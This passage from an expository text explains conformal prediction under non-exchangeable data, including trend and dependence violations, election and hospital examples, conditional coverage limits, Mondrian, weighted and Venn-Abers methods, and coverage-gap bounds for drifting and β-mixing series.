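Vovk recalls that Leibniz objected to the i.i.d. assumption in letters to Jacob Bernoulli, on the grounds that causes change and probabilities change with them. A forecaster can't prevent this but can often choose what to count as a case, and some choices make the cases much closer to exchangeable than others do.

Shuffling cases makes them exchangeable. If the company writes each day of a five-year record on a card, shuffles the cards, calibrates on 999 of them and forecasts the next, every order of the cards is equally likely. The cards are therefore exchangeable whatever trends or cold snaps the record contains, and the proof holds. But the next card may come from the second year, with later days already in the calibration set, so the guarantee applies to a random day from the archive, not to tomorrow.

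Barber and colleagues ran full conformal prediction on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. With a 90% target, coverage was 89.9% on the shuffled records and 85.2% in time order. A company that tests its intervals on shuffled data will therefore find coverage near 90% even if coverage is lower in use.

### Demand with a rising trend

If demand rises steadily, the days are not exchangeable, because the newest day is the most likely to have the highest demand. Suppose the island's software always predicts 500 MW and demand grows by exactly 1 MW a day. The last 19 errors are 1, 2, 3, ..., 19 MW, so the 90% margin is 18 MW and the interval ends at 518 MW. Tomorrow's demand is 520 MW, so the interval misses it and will miss every day after that. Step 2 fails because the new score always has the highest rank.

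The errors of a better forecaster could be exchangeable. If demand is a straight line plus independent noise, and the software has learned the line, only the noise remains in the errors. If the noise grows with demand, so that a typical error of 2% is 10 MW at a demand of 500 MW and 20 MW at 1,000 MW, the company should score the error as a percentage of the forecast. But if the software has the slope slightly wrong, the errors will still drift, though more slowly. Tests that run alongside the forecasts can detect this drift.

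Another common remedy is to forecast the change from one day to the next. This removes the trend but can make neighbouring changes dependent. If noise makes yesterday's peak unusually high, yesterday's change is large and today's is likely to be small or negative.

### Errors that resemble their neighbours

Even if every day's error has the same distribution, the errors may not be exchangeable. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) describe even short-range dependence as a strong violation of exchangeability. Their example builds each error from independent shocks that spill over into the following days. If a shock lasts two days, the first three errors are

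E₁ = W₀ + W₁, E₂ = W₁ + W₂, E₃ = W₂ + W₃.

Each error is the sum of two shocks, so all three have the same distribution. But E₁ and E₂ share the shock W₁ and have a correlation of one half, whereas E₁ and E₃ share no shocks. Swapping the second and third errors changes the joint distribution, so step 2 fails.

If errors are exchangeable, yesterday's error is no more informative about tomorrow's than any other day's, but here it is more informative. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the company uses a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, which misses 10% of the time on average. The interval misses 23% of the time on the day after an error of two standard deviations, but only 6% of the time on the day after an error of zero. Averaged over all histories, the new score's rank is still nearly uniform, which helps explain why Barber and Pananjady find that ordinary split conformal prediction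 often works well on time series. How much coverage it loses depends on how long the shocks last compared with the length of the record.

Dependence also makes the training and calibration data less separate. The first calibration days directly follow the last training days and share some of their shocks, so the trained forecaster is not independent of those calibration days. Barber and Pananjady add that the analysis is harder for forecasters with memory, which use the latest observations as inputs.

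But such forecasters may also remove the dependence. A forecast that accounts for how yesterday's shock carries over may leave errors that are close to independent, and the proof requires only the scores to be exchangeable, not the raw data. Barber and colleagues work through a case in which the inputs, such as the weather, are strongly correlated from day to day, and the outcomes are a linear function of them plus independent noise. With enough data, swapping two days then has almost no effect on the joint distribution of the errors from a least-squares regression, although the raw data are clearly not exchangeable.

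The company could also use longer blocks, such as weeks, as its units, since weeks depend on each other less than single days do. But a year of data then contains only 52 cases, and the weeks are still only approximately exchangeable, because the last days of one week and the first days of the next remain dependent.

### Many similar series

A hospital that forecasts patients' temperatures has many short series instead of one long one. Stocker and colleagues list such grouped data as a separate violation of exchangeability, because measurements from one patient are correlated even when the patients are independent. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (2022) also uses hospital patients as its example and treats each patient's whole series as one unit. These units are exchangeable if reordering the patients does not change the joint distribution of the series.

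Suppose the hospital wants an interval for a new patient's temperature on the third day after admission. It takes the third-day error of each of 99 earlier patients as a score and uses the 90th smallest score as the margin. The new patient's error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so coverage is 90%, no matter how strongly each patient's temperature depends on the previous day's.

Pooling ten days from each of 99 patients would give 990 scores but still only 99 exchangeable units. One very ill patient could have ten of the largest scores, and swapping a single day between two patients would change the joint distribution of the scores. Step 2 therefore holds for patients but not for pooled days.

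Two conditions limit what separate series can do:

- The other series must already have passed the step that the hospital wants to forecast. Last year's patients have. A power company with 99 neighbourhoods gets no such help with tomorrow's demand, because all of them reach tomorrow at the same time.
- The new series must come from the same circumstances as the old ones. Patients from one flu season may all be affected by it and still be exchangeable, just as the draws from Pólya's urn are dependent and exchangeable. But a winter patient is not exchangeable with 99 summer patients.

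The guarantee is also about a random patient on a given day. *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments* (2022) calls this cross-sectional validity and notes that the ordinary split method ignores the dependence among one patient's errors. If a patient's forecasts missed on the first two days, they may well miss again on the third.

### Counties on election night

On election night, the votes have already been cast, and a forecaster uses the counties that have reported to predict the rest. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès point out that if the roughly 3,000 US counties reported in a uniformly random order, they would be exchangeable, like balls drawn from a box without replacement.

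Counties do not actually report in random order. East coast counties report earlier than west coast ones, and large urban counties tend to report later than small rural ones. Curiel, Stewart and Williams (2021), in *The Blue Shift in the 2020 Election*, found that smaller and more Republican counties reported faster in most states. In Georgia, Joe Biden had 45.0% of the two-party vote at 11 p.m. and won 57% of the more than 1.4 million votes that came in over the next four hours. A random order of so many votes would almost never produce a gap that large.

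The counted and uncounted counties are therefore not exchangeable, so step 2 fails. Barber and colleagues simulated the problem by fitting their model to the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and predicting the other 1,957. Coverage was 74.3%, below the 90% target.

*The Washington Post* ran a conformal model on the night of the 2020 election. Stanford University's *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models* (2021) explains that the modellers had no representative sample of votes, so they assumed that the change in a county's vote since 2016, once it finished counting, was a guide to the change in similar counties. This is a weaker assumption than expecting counties to have similar totals. A rural county in Ohio and a suburb of Phoenix will have very different totals, but two demographically similar counties may well have shifted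 by similar amounts. The modellers tested the method on every presidential election from 1992 onwards, and its predictions closely matched the results. The assumption could still fail if, say, similar counties in the east and west moved differently.

### One-off events

The power company now plans an undersea cable to the island and wants to know how far the cost could exceed the budget. There is only one such cable, so the company has to choose which past projects count as comparable. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem.

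Suppose the company has built three undersea cables before, and they overran by 15%, 40% and 90%. With three cases, coverage can be at most 75%, and the limit is then the largest overrun, so the company would conclude that the new cable will overrun by at most 90% with probability 75%. The company has also completed 39 construction projects of all kinds. For the same coverage, it would use the 30th smallest of their overruns, which might be only 20%. Each limit is valid if the new cable is exchangeable with the cases used to compute it, but the proof doesn't determine which cases to use. The three cables are more plausibly exchangeable with the new one, while the 39 projects allow higher coverage and a more stable limit.

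Some forecasters construct comparable cases. *Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* (2025) treats individual poll results in a state as synthetic copies of that state's election result, and groups states by political leaning so that the calibration cases resemble the state being predicted. It assumes the margins are exchangeable. This assumption would fail if every pollster missed the same group of voters, because the polls would then agree with one another but differ from the result.

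The difficulty lies in what a probability means for a single event. Vovk describes two principles that Kolmogorov used to connect his mathematics with the world. The first is that an event's probability is close to its frequency when the same conditions recur many times, so it does not apply to a one-off event. The second is that an event of very small probability will practically never happen on a single trial. This applies to a single cable, but a 10% chance of a miss is not very small. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would require 999 comparable projects, which the company does not have. Barber and colleagues also note that if the new case bears no resemblance to the past ones, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

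A forecaster's past forecasts are sometimes better calibration data than past instances of the event being forecast. An analyst who has put probabilities on 200 unrelated yes-or-no questions can score each one as one minus the probability given to the correct answer, and calibrate on those scores. The questions can be about anything, as long as the new one is exchangeable with the old ones in how hard it is for this analyst. A very hard question that clients bring in a crisis is not exchangeable with the routine ones they bring most of the year.

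## What a coverage guarantee does not promise

The coverage proof averages over every calibration set that a company might have collected and every day it might have to forecast. On a given evening, though, the island's operator has 19 particular errors and one particular tomorrow, perhaps with a storm warning. The operator could take "90% coverage" to mean any of four things:

- Averaged over everything: if many operators each collected 19 errors and forecast one more day, 90% of their intervals would hold.
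- For this calibration set: the operator keeps its margin of 26 MW, and 90% of all future days stay within it.
- For this kind of case: the intervals hold on 90% of stormy days, and also on 90% of calm days.
- For this very forecast: given everything the operator knows tonight, tomorrow's peak has a 90% chance of lying between 474 and 526 MW.

Exchangeability guarantees marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over both the past data and the new case. The other three statements are forms of conditional coverage, because each holds fixed something that marginal coverage averages over. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) distinguishes eight notions of validity, according to which of the past data, the new case's inputs and its outcome are held fixed.

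### Coverage for one calibration set

A company usually sets its margin once and uses it for months. If the past errors used to set it happened to be small, the margin is too narrow for that whole period.

The size of this effect has an exact formula if the cases are i.i.d. and the scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur. Replace each score by its percentile, the probability that a fresh score falls at or below it. The percentiles of n i.i.d. scores are n independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. The margin q is the k-th smallest score, and its percentile is exactly the coverage that the company will get from now on. Coverage given the calibration set therefore behaves like the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which follows the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is c = k/(n + 1), the marginal coverage from the proof, and its standard deviation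 is

√(c(1 − c)/(n + 2)).

For a 90% target this gives:

| Past errors | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.900 | 0.065 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.901 | 0.030 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.009 | less than 0.001% |

A company with a thousand past forecast errors will almost always have coverage between 88% and 92%, while the island's margin has a one-in-five chance of covering fewer than 85% of future days.

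A company that wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage needs a larger margin. Coverage falls short when at least k of the n uniform numbers lie below 0.9, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. With a thousand errors, the company should take the 916th smallest instead of the 901st. Vovk also gives a simpler rule, which he calls somewhat crude. It lowers α by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the accepted chance of falling short, and here it gives the 940th smallest error. The largest of n errors covers fewer than 90% of future days with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 29. With fewer than 29 errors, no finite margin is enough, whereas marginal coverage needs only nine.

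Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a guarantee on coverage given the calibration set needs i.i.d. data, and that exchangeability is not enough. Suppose the 19 past errors and tomorrow's error are dealt from a shuffled deck of cards numbered 1 to 20. The operator has seen every card but tomorrow's, so its value is known. If it is 19 or 20, the interval is certain to miss it, and otherwise the interval is certain to cover it. Marginal coverage is still 90%, but coverage given the calibration set is always either 0% or 100%.

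Full conformal prediction can fail in a similar way even on i.i.d. data. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, at α = 0.1, nearly one large dataset in ten gives prediction sets that miss every future case. The score is highly artificial, and they expect many ordinary scores to behave better, but no theorem guarantees this for all of them.

### Coverage for one kind of case

If nine days in ten on the island are calm, an interval that holds on 95% of calm days and 45% of stormy days has 90% coverage. The misses then cluster on stormy days, when they do the operator the most harm. Vovk gives the example of a method with a 5% error rate that errs for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both groups could object to the 5% figure.

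He measured the effect on a public collection of 4,601 spam and ordinary email messages. He trained a classifier on 2,602 of them, calibrated it on 999 and tested it on 1,000, using eight random splits and a target error rate of 5%. The error rate averaged 5.75% overall, but 3.64% for ordinary email and 9.06% for spam.

The remedy is to calibrate each group separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. The margin for a stormy day then comes only from past stormy days. The proof still holds within each group because, once we know which days were stormy, reordering them among themselves leaves their joint distribution unchanged. When Vovk calibrated email and spam separately, the error rates were 5.10% and 5.15%, but the share of messages whose set contained both answers rose from 0.41% to 1.15%.

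In the spam test, the groups depend on the answer, which isn't known in advance, so the method compares "spam" with the scores of past spam and "email" with those of past email. On the island, the same approach would guarantee that when demand exceeds 520 MW, the set includes "yes" at least 90% of the time. Marginal coverage doesn't guarantee this. If demand exceeds 520 MW on only 8% of days, a forecaster who always answers "no" has 92% coverage.

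The operator has to choose the groups before looking at the calibration scores. For a 90% target, each group needs at least 9 cases of its own, and Vovk advises against groups of fewer than about 100. Suppose the operator divides a year of days by weekday, season and storm warning, which makes 56 groups. If one day in ten has a storm warning, the 28 groups with warnings have one or two days each, so their intervals would be infinite.

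### Why no method can cover every single case

The finest grouping puts each forecast in its own group. Tomorrow's exact combination of temperature, wind and recent demand will never recur, so coverage for that forecast requires at least coverage at one exact value x of the inputs. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions, and Vovk proved a version of their result.

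Suppose a method guarantees

P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for every distribution of the data and practically every x. Suppose also that the inputs are continuous, so that no exact value has a positive probability. Then at every x, the method's prediction set includes any outcome you care to name, however absurd, with probability at least 1 − α. The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues is short, and it works for the island as follows:

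1. Pick an exact temperature, say 18.37 degrees, and an absurd peak of 5,000 MW. Imagine a second island that is identical to the real one, except that one day in a million has exactly this temperature and this peak.
2. On the second island, a day of exactly 18.37 degrees always has a peak of 5,000 MW, because ordinary days hit that exact temperature with probability zero. The guarantee has to hold there too, so the set for 18.37 degrees includes 5,000 MW with probability at least 90%.
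3. A record of a thousand days from the second island contains one of the strange days with probability at most 0.1%. Without one, the record looks just like a record from the real island and leads to the same set. So on the real island, the set for 18.37 degrees includes 5,000 MW with probability at least 89.9%.
4. Making the strange day rarer still pushes this figure up to 90%, and the same argument works for any other temperature and any other peak.

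Since the set must include each possible outcome with probability 90%, its total length is infinite with probability at least 90%. A method does equally well if it ignores the data and returns all possible values 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise. The result also applies when the real distribution is well behaved, because a finite record cannot rule out days with unusual behavior.

### Guarantees for most cases

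Marginal coverage limits how many cases can have poor coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, uses Markov's inequality to show that when overall coverage is 1 − α, at least a share 1 − δ of cases have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With 90% coverage overall, at least 80% of cases have coverage of 50% or more, but the worst 10% could have none. To be sure that 90% of cases have at least 90% coverage, a forecaster has to aim for 99% overall.

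The bound is tighter if coverage varies little from case to case. On four datasets with a 95% target, Colombo estimated the variance of coverage at between 0.007 and 0.015. With a variance of 0.01, at least 90% of cases have coverage of 65% or more, whereas Markov's inequality guarantees only 50%. However, each local estimate averages only a few neighbouring cases, so chance could account for much of the measured variance.

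A forecaster might want 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases, without naming the groups in advance. Aiming for 99% coverage overall achieves this, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can give much narrower intervals on average if the inputs are continuous. If the errors follow a normal distribution with constant spread, the average interval must be at least as wide as the ideal 99% interval, which is 57% wider than the ideal 90% one.

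Forecasters who are willing to assume that errors change smoothly with the inputs can do better by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new one. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, describes a compromise by Lei and Wasserman called "local validity". It holds for finite data without assumptions, and under mild conditions it approaches full conditional coverage as the data grow.

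### One-step forecasts, region by region

*Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) applies local weighting to time series, for both single steps and whole forecast paths. For a single step, its method, TRACK, weights each past forecast error by how close that forecast's inputs were to the new ones. The weighted 5% and 95% quantiles of the errors then set the limits of a 90% interval. The theory assumes the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and coverage approaches its target only as the series gets longer.

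He and Yang compared TRACK with split conformal prediction on simulated series of 5,000 points, using the last 1,000 as test points and repeating each simulation 100 times. In their second simulation, a linear regression on the latest 100 observations supplied the forecasts. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, took random values between 0 and 1, and the standard deviation of the noise was 0.5 + 3x₁x₂. The noise was therefore seven times as large in one corner of the input range as in the opposite one. He and Yang cut the range of each input in half and measured coverage in the four resulting regions:

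| | Overall | Both inputs low | Only x₁ high | Only x₂ high | Both inputs high | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 0.898 | 0.995 | 0.946 | 0.947 | 0.706 | 4.58 |
| TRACK | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.893 | 4.19 |

Split conformal prediction uses almost the same margin everywhere, and its overall coverage of 0.898 does not show how uneven that coverage is. Several methods that react to their own misses had nearly as uneven coverage. In another simulation, where the noise had the same size everywhere, split conformal prediction and local weighting both had even coverage and almost equal interval widths, so the weighting brought no benefit.

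He and Yang found the same pattern in hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They made the forecasts with random forests and used the last 2,000 as the test set. Split conformal prediction covered 0.903 of outcomes overall, but its coverage ranged from 0.807 to 1.000 across regions. TRACK's regional coverage ranged from 0.884 to 0.935, and its intervals were 22% narrower on average.

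Local weighting didn't always work so well. In a simulation where the size of the noise also drifted over time, TRACK covered only 0.794 and 0.835 of outcomes in the two outer regions, though split conformal prediction covered even fewer, 0.725 and 0.547. On data from a Texas wind farm, TRACK covered 0.814 in one region where split conformal prediction covered 0.878. A variant that weights absolute errors covered between 0.891 and 0.913 in all four regions of the wind data, but its intervals were somewhat wider than TRACK's.

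### Coverage and calibrated probabilities

Coverage fixes the probability and lets the interval vary from day to day. To decide whether to start the reserve plant, the operator needs the opposite. The event stays the same, demand above 520 MW, and the forecast is its probability. Such forecasts are calibrated if events that get a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other value:

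P(event happens | forecast is p) = p.

A 90% prediction set doesn't give the probability that a single answer is correct, because the error rate among sets with only one answer can differ from 10%. Conformal p-values aren't probabilities of the answers either. The earlier values of 0.35 for "yes" and 0.05 for "no", for example, don't add up to one.

Like marginal coverage, calibration is an average, so a useless forecast can be calibrated. If demand exceeds 520 MW on 15% of days, a forecast of 15% every evening is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the operator decide when to start the plant.

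Many models are poorly calibrated, and a common repair is isotonic regression. It sorts past cases with known outcomes by the model's probability, then finds the best-fitting set of new probabilities that never decreases along this order. This groups the cases into blocks, and each block's probability is the share of events in it. Vovk and Petej write in *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) that this repair sometimes leads to poor calibration, and they propose running the regression twice, with the new case added first as a "no" and then as a "yes". The two runs give the new case two probabilities, p₀ and p₁.

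Suppose the model gives tomorrow a probability of 0.6, and the record contains nine past days:

| Model's probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand above 520 MW? | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

If tomorrow enters as a "no", it joins the block of days from 0.3 to 0.5, which then has one "yes" in four days, so p₀ = 0.25. If tomorrow enters as a "yes", it joins the days from 0.65 to 0.8, which then have three "yes" days in four, so p₁ = 0.75.

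Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the data are exchangeable, the probability from the run with the true answer is perfectly calibrated. In that run, the new case is exchangeable with the others, so it is equally likely to be any member of its block. Its chance of being a "yes" is therefore the share of "yes" cases in the block, which is the probability the regression assigns.

The operator can't tell in advance which of the two probabilities comes from the true answer. With nine past days they are too far apart to be of much use, but the gap shrinks as the record grows. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that one additional case has little effect on an isotonic regression with many cases, so the two probabilities converge to a single value.

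Users who need one number have to merge the two. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives the formula

p = m + (p₁ − p₀)(1/2 − m),

where m is the midpoint of p₀ and p₁. If p₀ is 0.60 and p₁ is 0.70, the merged probability is 0.635, slightly closer to one half than the midpoint. Merging gives up the exact guarantee, but Vovk and colleagues report that in their tests the merged forecasts were consistently more accurate than those of existing methods.

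## How much coverage is lost when time order matters

Some failures of exchangeability harm coverage more than others. If the island's errors grow slightly from one year to the next, a 90% interval should still cover close to 90% of days. The coverage gap is the target coverage minus the coverage attained when exchangeability fails. For one-step-ahead forecasts, statisticians have proved bounds on this gap for data whose distribution changes and for data whose neighbouring values depend on each other.

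### Swapping tomorrow with a past day

Barber and colleagues compare the original sequence of cases with one in which tomorrow's case and the case from day i are swapped. If the data are exchangeable, the two sequences have the same distribution. Otherwise, the total variation distance between their distributions measures how much the swap changes the distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, if errors above 200 MW have probability 5% under one distribution and 12% under another, the distance is at least 0.07.

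Write dᵢ for the distance that results from swapping tomorrow with day i. Ordinary conformal prediction then satisfies

coverage gap ≤ (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1),

whatever the distribution of the data. When the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the bound reduces to the usual guarantee.

A forecaster who trusts some past days more than others can use weighted conformal prediction. Each past score gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and tomorrow's unknown score gets a weight of 1. The margin is the smallest past score such that the larger scores, together with the unknown one, hold at most a share α of the total weight. The bound becomes

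coverage gap ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

On the island, the two largest of the 19 past errors are 26 and 34 MW. Suppose the operator gives the nine most recent days a weight of 1 and the ten older days a weight of 1/2. Tomorrow also gets a weight of 1, so the total is 15. If the 34 MW error is an old one, it and tomorrow's unknown score together have (1/2 + 1)/15 = 10% of the weight, so the 90% margin is 26 MW, as before. If the 34 MW error is recent, the two have 13% of the weight, and the margin rises to 34 MW.

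The proof extends the argument about strange cases that works for exchangeable data:

1. Draw one of the n + 1 cases at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and swap it with tomorrow's case.
2. In any list of scores, call a position strange if its score exceeds the weighted quantile of the list. Strange positions hold at most a share α of the weight.
3. If the interval misses, then tomorrow's score is large enough to make its new position in the swapped list strange.
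4. The chance of this is the weighted average, over all positions i, of the probability that position i is strange in the list swapped at i. Going back to the original list changes each probability by at most dᵢ, and in the original list the weighted average is at most α. The interval therefore misses with probability at most α plus the weighted average of the dᵢ.

The argument depends only on the scores, so each dᵢ can be the distance between the two lists of scores. This distance is never larger than the distance between the two sequences of raw data, and it is often much smaller, because changing an input that the forecaster doesn't use doesn't change the scores.

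The bound can be small even when the series as a whole is far from exchangeable. Suppose an event has probability 51% on even days and 49% on odd days. Over a long enough record, the dependence on order is easy to detect. But a swap of two days is almost impossible to detect, and Barber and colleagues' bound limits the coverage gap to 4 percentage points. If demand instead grows by exactly 1 MW a day and the forecast never changes, every swap is obvious and every dᵢ is 1. The bound then allows a loss of all the coverage, and the interval does miss every day.

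If no two scores are equal, a similar bound limits how far coverage can exceed the target. Coverage tends to fall below the target when errors are growing and to exceed it when they are shrinking.

### Slow drift and sudden change

If the days are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of day i and tomorrow. Suppose the distribution drifts, so that a day k days before tomorrow differs from it by at most εk. A natural choice of weights is ρ^(n+1−i) for some ρ below 1, which gives yesterday's score a weight of ρ, the day before's ρ², and so on. Since each day of age adds at most 2ε to the distance, the gap is at most 2ε times the average age under these weights. That average is below 1/(1 − ρ), so

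coverage gap ≤ 2ε / (1 − ρ).

With ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, the coverage loss is at most 0.0002/0.01 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The errors of the company's mainland software have a standard deviation of 100 MW, so this ε corresponds to an average error that moves by 0.025 MW a day, or about 9 MW a year. With the same ε and equal weights on 1,000 past days, the bound is 10 percentage points.

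The actual loss can be far smaller. If the errors follow a bell curve and the average error has moved from zero to 25 MW over those 1,000 days, equal weights lose about 0.7 percentage points of coverage and the decaying weights about 0.2. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two days in the probability of any event, but coverage depends only on the probability of a miss on either side, which changes much less under a small shift.

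A smaller ρ reduces the weight of old errors faster, but the margin then depends on effectively fewer errors. Barber and colleagues measure this number with an effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For a long record, it is about 199 when ρ = 0.99 and 39 when ρ = 0.95. The unknown score also has at least 1 − ρ of the total weight, however long the record. With ρ = 0.99, the interval is therefore infinite for any coverage target of 99% or more, which is a problem for a forecaster who must divide a small α among many steps.

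A sudden change is harder. If the distribution changed k days ago and has been stable since, only the days before the change contribute to the bound, and

coverage gap ≤ ρᵏ.

With ρ = 0.99, the bound on coverage loss is 37 percentage points 100 days after the change and 5 points after 300 days. With ρ = 0.95, it is below 1 point after 100 days. Just after the change, no choice of weights gives a useful bound, because almost every score comes from the old distribution.

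The bound adds to the miss rate, so it also matters more when α is small. A loss of 2 percentage points raises the miss rate from 10% to 12% at a 90% coverage target, but from 1% to 3% at a 99% target.

A rolling window is a simple case of weighting that gives recent days a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) analyses the choice of window length and bounds how far coverage can be above or below the target when drift and dependence occur together.

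### The weights in simulations and on real data

Barber and colleagues simulated series of 2,000 points, where each point had four inputs and an outcome that was a linear function of them plus noise. The coefficients stayed fixed in one setting, jumped after points 500 and 1,500 in another, and moved steadily from their first values to their last in a third. After the first 100 points, they forecast each point from all earlier ones. They ran each setting 200 times.

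The comparison had three versions of full conformal prediction. The first, the ordinary version, used a least-squares forecaster and equal weights. The second kept the forecaster but weighted the scores with ρ = 0.99. The third also weighted the forecaster's training data, so the regression followed recent points more closely. Full conformal prediction normally rules out a forecaster that weights its training data unequally, so Barber and colleagues carry out the random swap from the proof before fitting the model.

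They ran the same three versions on the Australian electricity transfers, again with a 90% target. Each entry gives coverage, with the average interval width in parentheses:

| | No change | Two jumps | Steady drift | Electricity transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 (3.31) | 0.835 (5.99) | 0.838 (3.73) | 0.852 (0.565) |
| Weighted scores | 0.907 (3.39) | 0.884 (6.83) | 0.888 (4.29) | 0.890 (0.606) |
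| Weighted scores and forecaster | 0.907 (3.42) | 0.906 (4.13) | 0.907 (3.45) | 0.893 (0.527) |

Weighting the scores alone recovered most of the lost coverage but widened the intervals, because the forecaster was still learning from outdated data. Weighting the forecaster as well made the intervals narrower than the ordinary ones in all three settings where the data changed, and 31% narrower in the setting with the two jumps. When nothing changed, the weights made the intervals about 3% wider.

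These figures are averages over time, and coverage was lower in some periods. The ordinary version's coverage dropped steeply after each jump. On the electricity data, it stayed below target for a long stretch in the middle of the record, when transfers were noisier than before or after.

For the 2020 election, Barber and colleagues weighted each Eastern county by how closely its 2016 population resembled that of the county to be predicted, with an effective sample size of 100. Coverage rose from 74.3% to 82.0%, and to 84.0% when the forecaster also used the weights. With the quantile regression score, it rose from 78.2% to 83.6% without weights in the forecaster and 83.5% with them. Coverage stayed at least 6 points below the 90% target. The weights help only if counties with similar populations behave alike, which was apparently only partly true across different parts of the country.

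### Why dependence alone costs little

The swap bound is of little use for a series whose neighbouring errors resemble each other. Suppose each day brings a random shock that affects the forecast error on that day and the next ten days (a moving average of order 10). Today's and tomorrow's errors share ten of their eleven shocks, so they are nearly equal. A swap puts an unrelated error from months ago next to today's, so the swapped series is easy to tell from the original. For absolute errors and equal weights, the swap bound allows a coverage loss of more than 25 percentage points in this example.

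Yet split conformal prediction usually does well on such data. Barber and Pananjady explain why by comparing whole stretches of the series instead of single days. Take ten scores, the last of which is tomorrow's. Delete the third to the seventh, which leaves

1, 2 | 8, 9, 10.

Now delete the fourth to the eighth instead, and move the end of the series to the front:

9, 10 | 1, 2, 3.

Each list has two neighbouring scores, then a break, then three more neighbouring scores. The first list ends with tomorrow's score, and the second ends with the score of day 3. Short-range dependence looks the same in both lists because neighbours stay together. The switch coefficient is the total variation distance between two such lists, averaged over every day that can take the last place. It depends on τ, the number of deleted scores, and is zero for exchangeable data.

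To bound the coverage, Barber and Pananjady delete τ scores, swap one list for the other, and put the deleted scores back. Deleting or restoring τ of the n + 1 scores shifts the threshold's relative rank by at most τ/(n + 1), and the swap lowers coverage by at most the switch coefficient. The total loss is therefore at most τ/(n + 1) plus the switch coefficient, with τ chosen to make that sum as small as possible.

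For a stationary series, the switch coefficient is at most twice the mixing coefficient β(τ). This coefficient takes the series before and after a gap of τ days, and measures the distance between the joint distribution of the two parts and the distribution they would have if they were independent. A series is β-mixing if β(τ) falls to zero as the gap grows. If the forecaster uses no recent outcomes as inputs and comes from separate data, then

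coverage gap ≤ τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ) for every τ.

In the moving average of order 10, errors on either side of a ten-day gap share no shocks, so β(10) = 0. With n = 500 past errors, the loss is at most 10/501, or 2.0 percentage points. The bound falls to 0.2 points with 5,000 errors and rises to 9.9 with 100. In most series the dependence fades but never reaches zero, so the best τ balances the loss from a longer gap against the remaining dependence. If β(τ) halves with every extra day, starting from β(0) = 1, then n = 500 gives a bound of 2.2 points at τ = 9 or 10.

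Barber and Pananjady checked coverage on moving averages of various orders, running a million trials for each plotted point. The loss appeared to grow in proportion to the order and shrink as 1/n, which matches the bound.

They also prove that the bound cannot be much improved. Their worst-case series usually consists of independent draws but, with a small probability, climbs by one step every day instead. When it climbs, tomorrow's score is nearly always the largest so far, so the interval misses the outcome. At a 90% target, the coverage loss on such a series can reach 22.5% of the bound, so no bound that holds for all stationary β-mixing series can be more than about four and a half times as tight.

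When the company trains its forecaster on the earlier part of the same series, the first calibration days still depend on the training data. The bound then sets aside a second stretch of τ* days after training:

coverage gap ≤ (τ + ατ*)/(n − τ* + 1) + 2β(τ) + 2β(τ*).

With τ and τ* both equal to 10, the bound for the moving average with 500 calibration days is 2.2 points, slightly above the earlier 2.0. The deletion happens only in the proof, so the company can calibrate on all 500 days.

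Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2024) had already proved in *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* that the loss vanishes for β-mixing data, but their bound shrinks more slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is √(τ/n), while Barber and Pananjady's is τ/n. For the moving average with 500 errors, the slower bound is 14 percentage points instead of 2, and halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. The square root arises because the proof by Oliveira and colleagues controls how far coverage can deviate for a single calibration set. These deviations largely cancel in marginal coverage, which averages over calibration sets. Their approach has the advantage of also bounding the fraction of outcomes that the intervals cover over a test period.

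In their experiments, coverage fell noticeably only when dependence was extreme. They simulated series in which each value was λ times the previous one plus fresh noise, and forecast the next value with three kinds of model, using 1,000 training points and 500 calibration points. Coverage stayed above 89% for λ up to 0.99 and fell substantially only from about 0.999. On minute-by-minute prices for the euro, Brent crude oil and the S&P 500 in 2021, coverage over the year was at least 89.5%. It was lower in volatile periods, at 87.6% for the euro with 500 calibration points, but using 5,000 calibration points raised it to 89.85%.

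### Forecasters that use recent outcomes

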